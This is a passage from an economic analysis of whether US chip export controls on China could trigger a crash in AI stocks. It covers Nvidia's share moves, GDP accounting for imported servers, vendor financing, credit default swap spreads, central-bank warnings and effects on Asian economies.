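The earlier record also gives the claim little support. Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, in the middle of a crash over tariffs. It released the November 2026 rule after Nvidia had lost a third of its value in six weeks. It agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, days after Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, so falling prices can't explain that decision. The December 2025 easing fits the claim a little better, since Nvidia had fallen by more than 10% the month before, although the S&P 500 reached a record that week.

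If investors believe that politicians will retreat, share prices become a worse measure of what a control would cost. Suppose a permanent cutoff would reduce Nvidia's value by 20%, and investors think there is a 50% chance that Washington will reverse it before it does any harm. The shares then fall by only 10% on the announcement. Officials who see that modest fall may decide the cutoff is safe and keep it, and the other half of the loss would follow. Officials could also make the opposite mistake if shares fall for some other reason and they respond by dropping a control that was doing little damage.

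### Extrapolating to a total cutoff

After each of these events, Chinese companies could still buy or rent some American chips, so investors have never had to price the loss of licensed sales, remote access and diverted chips together. Adding up the first-day falls wouldn't show how far shares would drop in a total cutoff, because each price already reflected some expectation of what Washington would do next.

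The remote-access rule comes closest. Nvidia's shares fell 4.1% that day, which cut its market value by about $160 billion. Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. After subtracting product costs, and then tax of about a sixth, that is roughly $27 billion to $39 billion in lost profit. Nvidia's shares were trading at about 12 times expected yearly earnings just before the rule, according to Khaleej Times, so a permanent loss of that size would reduce its market value by about $330 billion to $465 billion. The actual fall was at most half of that. Investors may have expected Nvidia to resell the chips or BIS to grant licences, or they may have already allowed for some tightening.

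An earnings multiple of 12 was Nvidia's lowest since 2012. By mid-November, its shares had already lost most of the premium investors pay for fast growth. Those who predict a crash say a cutoff would destroy that premium. If a cutoff reduced Nvidia's profit by 8%, the multiple would have to drop from 12 to about 7 for the company's value to fall by 44%.

Yet in the same weeks, investors quickly changed their minds about what Nvidia was worth. Its shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the company raised its forecast for next year's growth. Almost all of that fall must have come from a lower multiple, not lower expected profits. Calacanis and Palihapitiya are therefore right that AI shares can crash without a matching loss of sales. But this crash does not fit their argument well, because it began weeks before the rule and the two largest moves followed news about Nvidia's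 accounts and its chief executive.

The next useful test will come around 17 February 2027, when the rule's grace period for existing rentals ends. If BIS refuses many licences, investors could compare the share prices of operators that had Chinese tenants with those of similar operators that had none. A large fall in only the first group would mean the damage was limited to companies that had lost customers, while a fall in both would mean investors saw the loss of Chinese tenants as a threat to the whole business of renting out AI chips.

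## Would a fall in AI stocks spread to the wider economy?

Losing Chinese customers would do little direct damage to the American economy. Even if Nvidia lost the $62 billion at the top of Jefferies' forecast and sold none of the chips elsewhere, the loss would be less than 0.2% of US GDP, and much of that money would have gone to factories in Asia. A cutoff could cause a recession only if AI shares fell far enough that households spent less, companies struggled to borrow and hyperscalers stopped building data centres.

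One estimate, which uses the Federal Reserve's economic model, is that losing the whole AI boom would cut American growth by about half a percentage point in the first year. The damage could be greater if many borrowers defaulted at once. By late November 2026, the price of insuring the debts of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, implied a more than 50% chance that the company would default within five years.

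### Household wealth and spending

People who own shares tend to spend a little more when prices rise and a little less when they fall. The consultancy Pantheon estimated that American households' holdings of seven big technology companies gained $3.8 trillion in 2025, and that the gain added 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth late that year, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly two and a half cents of extra spending for each dollar of extra wealth.

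Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week that ended on 20 November. By the same ratio, American households would have cut their spending by roughly $100 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP, if they had owned all those shares and the prices had never recovered. War on the Rocks reported in 2025 that Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had estimated that an AI crash could cost American households $20 trillion, about five times the Nasdaq's loss in that week. A loss that large would reduce spending by about 1.5% of GDP.

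Consumer spending could slow even without a crash. JPMorgan expects US consumption growth to fall from 2.6% in 2026 to 1.7% in 2027 as the boost from AI wealth fades, according to HK01's *摩通：2027年美國GDP降到1.9% AI熱潮退坡但不熄火*. The bank also warns that if AI investments prove unprofitable, household wealth and data-centre spending would fall together.

### Why imported chips add little to GDP

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up spending by households, businesses, the government and foreign buyers, then subtract imports, because some of that spending is on goods made abroad. Suppose an American company building a data centre spends $30 million on servers from Taiwan and $10 million on American builders. Investment rises by $40 million and imports by $30 million, so American GDP rises by only $10 million. If the company cancels the project, most of the lost production is in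 Taiwan.

Extra spending on data centres had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model to estimate that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, assuming that imports made up 75% of it. Including the effect of gains in AI shares brings the total to 0.6%.

Those percentages describe the level of GDP, while many other estimates describe its growth rate. If data-centre spending raises GDP by 1% this year and stays at the new level next year, it adds a percentage point to growth this year and nothing next year, though GDP is still 1% higher than it would have been. If the spending then disappears, growth falls by a percentage point. AI investment therefore adds to growth only while it is rising.

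The growth estimates in the table come from four reports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) covers work by three Federal Reserve economists, and Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* quotes Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe. Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026) gives the IMF's estimate, and TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* gives that of Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist.

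| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius | 2025 | Growth | "Basically zero" |
| IMF | 2025 | Growth | 0.5 points |
| Fed economists | Last quarter of 2025 | Growth, annual rate | 0.14 points (0.75 before subtracting imports) |
| Fed economists | First quarter of 2026 | Growth, annual rate | 0.73 points |
| Tedeschi, computers only | First quarter of 2026 | Growth, annual rate | 0.4 points (1.7 before subtracting imports) |
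| Furman, data centres only | Up to third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP | 0.3% |
| Furman, with share gains | Up to third quarter of 2026 | Level of GDP | 0.6% |

The two estimates for early 2026 differ partly because the Fed economists also counted software, buildings and power equipment. Their results vary a lot from quarter to quarter because companies import servers in bursts, so a single quarter is a poor guide to what a bust would cost.

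### How much growth a bust would cost

Chamath Palihapitiya's range for lost growth is 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. In Furman's simulation, losing the data-centre boom and all the gains in AI shares would take about half a point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". The first-year loss matches the bottom of Palihapitiya's range.

JPMorgan forecasts US growth of 1.9% for 2027. Subtracting Palihapitiya's range from that would leave slow growth of 0.4 to 1.4%, though at the lower end GDP could easily shrink for a quarter or two.

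A smaller cut in investment would reduce GDP by less. The largest American hyperscalers are on course to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 at 8,700*, and JPMorgan expects such spending to grow by 48% in 2027. If they cancelled that increase, they would spend about $380 billion less than planned. Three-quarters of that would have gone on imports, and some of the data centres are abroad, so American GDP would fall by less than 0.3%. There is no sign yet of such a retreat. Five hyperscalers together plan to spend more than $1 trillion a year in both 2027 and 2028, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, cited in Asianet Newsable's *Global Economic Growth Expected to Remain Resilient in 2027 Report*.

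Furman's estimate could still be too low. The Fed's model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, but busts cause bankruptcies that a later boom doesn't reverse. The model also assumes the Fed would cut interest rates if demand weakened. But inflation is above the Fed's target, and JPMorgan expects three rate rises by March.

Other effects would limit the damage. The AI boom has helped to keep interest rates high, which hurts housing and other construction, so those industries could partly recover if the boom ended. American investment outside computing and data centres has dropped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that demand for memory chips and other data-centre parts has pushed up inflation. If that demand fell, the Fed would have more room to cut rates. Companies would also keep the AI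 tools they already use.

### Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave

Companies' ability to raise money is harder to model because much of it depends on vendor financing from Nvidia. In vendor financing, a supplier helps customers pay for its products by investing in those customers, guaranteeing their debts or promising to buy from them.

CoreWeave's lenders worry mainly that nobody will rent its chips. In September 2025, Nvidia promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers, in a deal reported at $6.3 billion that runs until 2032. If CoreWeave finds enough customers, Nvidia pays nothing. The promise makes lenders more willing to lend CoreWeave money, which it can spend on more Nvidia chips.

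Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million from its shareholders and an $800 million loan, and then its customers leave. Without help from Nvidia, it defaults, and the lender seizes the chips and sells them for $500 million. The shareholders lose $200 million and the lender loses $300 million. If Nvidia has promised to rent the idle chips, the neocloud can keep repaying its loan, and Nvidia's shareholders bear much of the cost.

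Nvidia can't drop a binding promise because its own shares have fallen, so if it withdrew, it would more likely refuse to make new ones. Existing lenders would keep their protection, but neoclouds would have to pay more to expand or to replace maturing loans, and some would fail. Nvidia would lose chip sales as a result. Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading said Nvidia "has been called the 'Bank of AI'" and wondered whether smaller companies would lose funding if it stepped back, according to Financial Express.

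Nvidia can easily afford the CoreWeave promise, since $6.3 billion is about five days of its sales, but the larger commitments it was discussing in July could be much harder to cover. Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies* cites a Bloomberg report that these could exceed $750 billion, nearly two years of revenue at Nvidia's current rate. They included a project with South Korea's SK Group worth more than $500 billion and a guarantee of up to $250 billion to help OpenAI lease computing capacity. Parkiet's *Rynki finansowe ostrzegają Nvidię przed wydatkami na AI* reports that Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases.

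Hyperscalers depend on Nvidia's help much less because they have profits from advertising, shopping and software, and can sell bonds in their own names. They also provide similar help to others. Google, for example, agreed to back lease payments at five data centres for Anthropic, which helped Anthropic get a $35 billion loan, Parkiet reports.

But hyperscalers are also borrowing more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in July that for the first time since it listed its shares in 2004, it had spent more cash in a quarter than it took in. Oracle's credit rating is the lowest investment grade. If a cutoff hurt the neoclouds, hyperscalers could buy the neoclouds' chips cheaply, but a general loss of confidence in AI would make borrowing more expensive for hyperscalers too.

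### Credit spreads in November and December

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, which pays out if the company defaults. In June, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for five years cost about $40,000 a year. On 25 November, it cost a record $147,000 a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *AA, For Now* (2026).

The chance of default within five years is roughly 1 − e^(−5s/(1−R)), where s is the spread and R is the share of their money that lenders would recover in a default. The table assumes the usual recovery rate of 40%. The July spreads come from Protos, and the November spreads come from Freedom Bunker and from *Le retour de Jensen Huang n'apporte guère de répit aux titres*, by Tom Westbrook and Sruthi Shankar.

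| Company | Late July 2026 | About 25 November 2026 | Implied chance of default within five years, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 82 | 147 | 12% |
| Oracle | 215 | 356 | 26% |
| SoftBank | – | 501 | 34% |
| CoreWeave | 855 | 1,314 | 67% |

These percentages probably overstate the danger, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and buyers may be protecting themselves against losses on other AI investments. But the spreads are still a problem for companies that need to borrow. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded nearly 18%, and it would be hard to make money on new data centres at that rate.

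Jensen Huang's return rescued Nvidia's share price on 23 November but didn't reassure lenders. Two days later, the rating agency S&P said it might lower Nvidia's AA rating, probably by one step, within 90 days. S&P cited concerns about the board's independence, the company's reliance on Huang and possible export-control violations, but not lost sales to China. Alberto Gallo, who runs the hedge fund Andromeda Capital, told Westbrook and Shankar that the riskiest data-centre bonds were still falling because investors doubted both the demand for AI and the support companies were giving each other.

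Palihapitiya said on a podcast in early December that spreads had continued to widen after Huang's return, according to 24/7 Wall St., whose summary gives no figures. Around the same time, a report that OpenAI's revenue had fallen short sent Oracle's shares to their lowest in three years.

### Lenders to data centres in Southeast Asia

Banks that lent to Southeast Asian data centres could lose money even if the rest of the AI industry did well. If an operator loses its Chinese tenants and defaults, its bank will have to sell the chips or find someone to run them.

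The November rule makes it harder to sell the chips or find a new tenant. Chinese companies might pay the most for used Nvidia chips, but the bank can't sell to them without a licence. A tenant from another country could rent the existing chips, but an operator that wanted to attract one with newer chips might have to wait, because Nvidia has put new orders in the region on hold. The building and its power connection should keep more of their value than the chips if companies still want data centres there.

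The sums look small compared with the rest of the AI boom. Malaysia imported roughly 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, which would be worth $11 billion at $40,000 each. That total includes chips that no Chinese company uses, and it is still less than 4% of what hyperscalers are borrowing through bonds in 2026. It leaves out buildings and anything imported in 2026. Losses on this scale would mainly hurt operators and regional banks, but they would become a wider problem if lenders in America and Europe decided that their own data-centre loans were equally risky.

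### Official warnings

Central banks and the IMF have warned about a crash in AI stocks, but the main scenarios they and Goldman Sachs have published are about a general loss of confidence in AI, not a halt in chip sales to China.

Goldman's scenario of an S&P 500 near 5,600, at 17 times earnings, implies earnings of about $329 per index share, a fifth below the $415 that the bank forecasts for 2027. In Goldman's central forecast, the index instead reaches 8,700 within a year, while earnings growth slows from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026).

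The most alarming official estimate comes from the Bank of England, which said in July 2026 that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2%, as LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reported. Only about 36% of the damage would come through falling share prices and almost half through bond markets, according to Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* (2026). For example, hedge funds with losses on borrowed money could sell government bonds to raise cash, which would raise interest rates for everyone. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted in July that hedge funds were borrowing much more to invest in shares.

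The Bank's next report, on 26 November, put hyperscalers' bond sales for the year at more than $305 billion. It described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. For example, several lenders may be relying on Nvidia's promises without knowing how many others are doing the same. Hyperscalers' debts and commitments, including off-balance-sheet guarantees, exceed $4 trillion, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (2026).

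Yet AI shares fell sharply twice in 2026 without setting off the chain of events that the Bank of England fears. The Bank found "no spillover to core markets" from July's fall, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. It found only limited effects from November's, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Both falls had partly reversed by the time the Bank reported on the second, so they are weak evidence of what a year-long fall would do.

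The IMF's 2026 annual report warned that an "AI bust" could harm economies, banks and public finances, especially in countries with heavy debts. But Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in August that a cooling AI market was "not high on the list" of his worries, according to Financial Express' *Jamie Dimon dismisses AI slowdown fears*.

American employers cut about 6,000 jobs in November, though forecasters had expected them to add tens of thousands. The crash in AI shares didn't cause the cuts, because the government's survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th, and most of the month's fall in share prices came after that.

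### Taiwan, South Korea and China

The imports that protect American GDP come largely from Asia. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that Taiwan's trade surplus had reached 24% of its GDP, mostly because of AI. Chipmaking provided 13 to 15% of Taiwan's GDP in 2023, before most of the boom. If hyperscalers cut their orders by a third, Taiwan could have a deep recession while America had a mild slowdown. A halt in sales to China would have that effect only if other customers didn't buy the chips instead.

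South Korea depends on Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for AI chips. Gains in their shares helped push up the country's main share index by 78% in the first months of 2026, so Korean households and investors have more wealth to lose. Bad news about American AI companies quickly affects Asian markets. In early December, slower growth than expected at OpenAI sent chip shares in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea down by 2 to 5%.

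China sells equipment for American data centres too, and technology goods made up about a third of its exports by August. But its factories import many of the parts. If foreign orders fall, those imports also fall, which limits the damage to GDP.

Chinese shares could fall much further than Chinese GDP. Suppose a factory sells $100 of data-centre equipment, spends $60 on imported parts and $30 on wages and rent, and keeps $10 as profit, adding $40 to China's GDP. If it loses a fifth of its orders but still pays the same wages and rent, its contribution to GDP falls by a fifth, to $32, while its profit falls by four-fifths, to $2. Chinese technology companies would also lose rented compute in a cutoff. Hong Kong's main technology index fell 13% in the two weeks after the remote-access rule, led by Alibaba, according to Mint.

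Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argued that China could cope with an AI crash better than America because the state provides much of its AI funding. The article assumed that AI models had stopped improving much, which has turned out to be wrong. State funding could still protect Chinese AI developers from nervous investors, though it wouldn't replace any orders Chinese exporters lost.

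### Trigger or cause

A halt in sales to China would be the cause of a crash if AI companies would otherwise have been fine, but merely the trigger if they were so fragile that other bad news would soon have done the same damage.

The events of 2026 mostly support the view that a halt would be a trigger. Nvidia's credit spread doubled in July, when reports of its huge new commitments worried investors, and its shares began to fall weeks before the remote-access rule. Lenders stayed nervous after he returned, and the disappointing news from OpenAI in December was unrelated to export controls.

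But fragile companies don't always fail. CoreWeave might survive for years if demand for compute keeps growing, and could use the time to pay down its debts. In that case, a halt that triggered its bankruptcy in 2027 would have done real harm, even though its debts had made it vulnerable.

The clearest evidence of why neoclouds' spreads rose would come if Washington licensed most Chinese rentals again. If spreads then returned to their early-summer level, lost Chinese demand was probably the main problem. If they stayed high, lenders were worried about something else. Huang's return in November was a partial test of whether his departure had raised spreads, and it did not bring them down.

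Without a reversal, the order of events would help show whether the halt caused a crash. If hyperscalers cut their 2027 budgets or OpenAI's growth stalls before Chinese tenants have to leave in February, a later crash would probably have happened anyway. The halt would look much more like a cause if budgets and AI revenue hold up but neoclouds start defaulting soon after February, beginning with those that lost Chinese tenants. Banks' internal records could settle individual cases by showing whether a lender refused a loan because of lost Chinese tenants, doubts about Nvidia's promises or weak demand across all customers.
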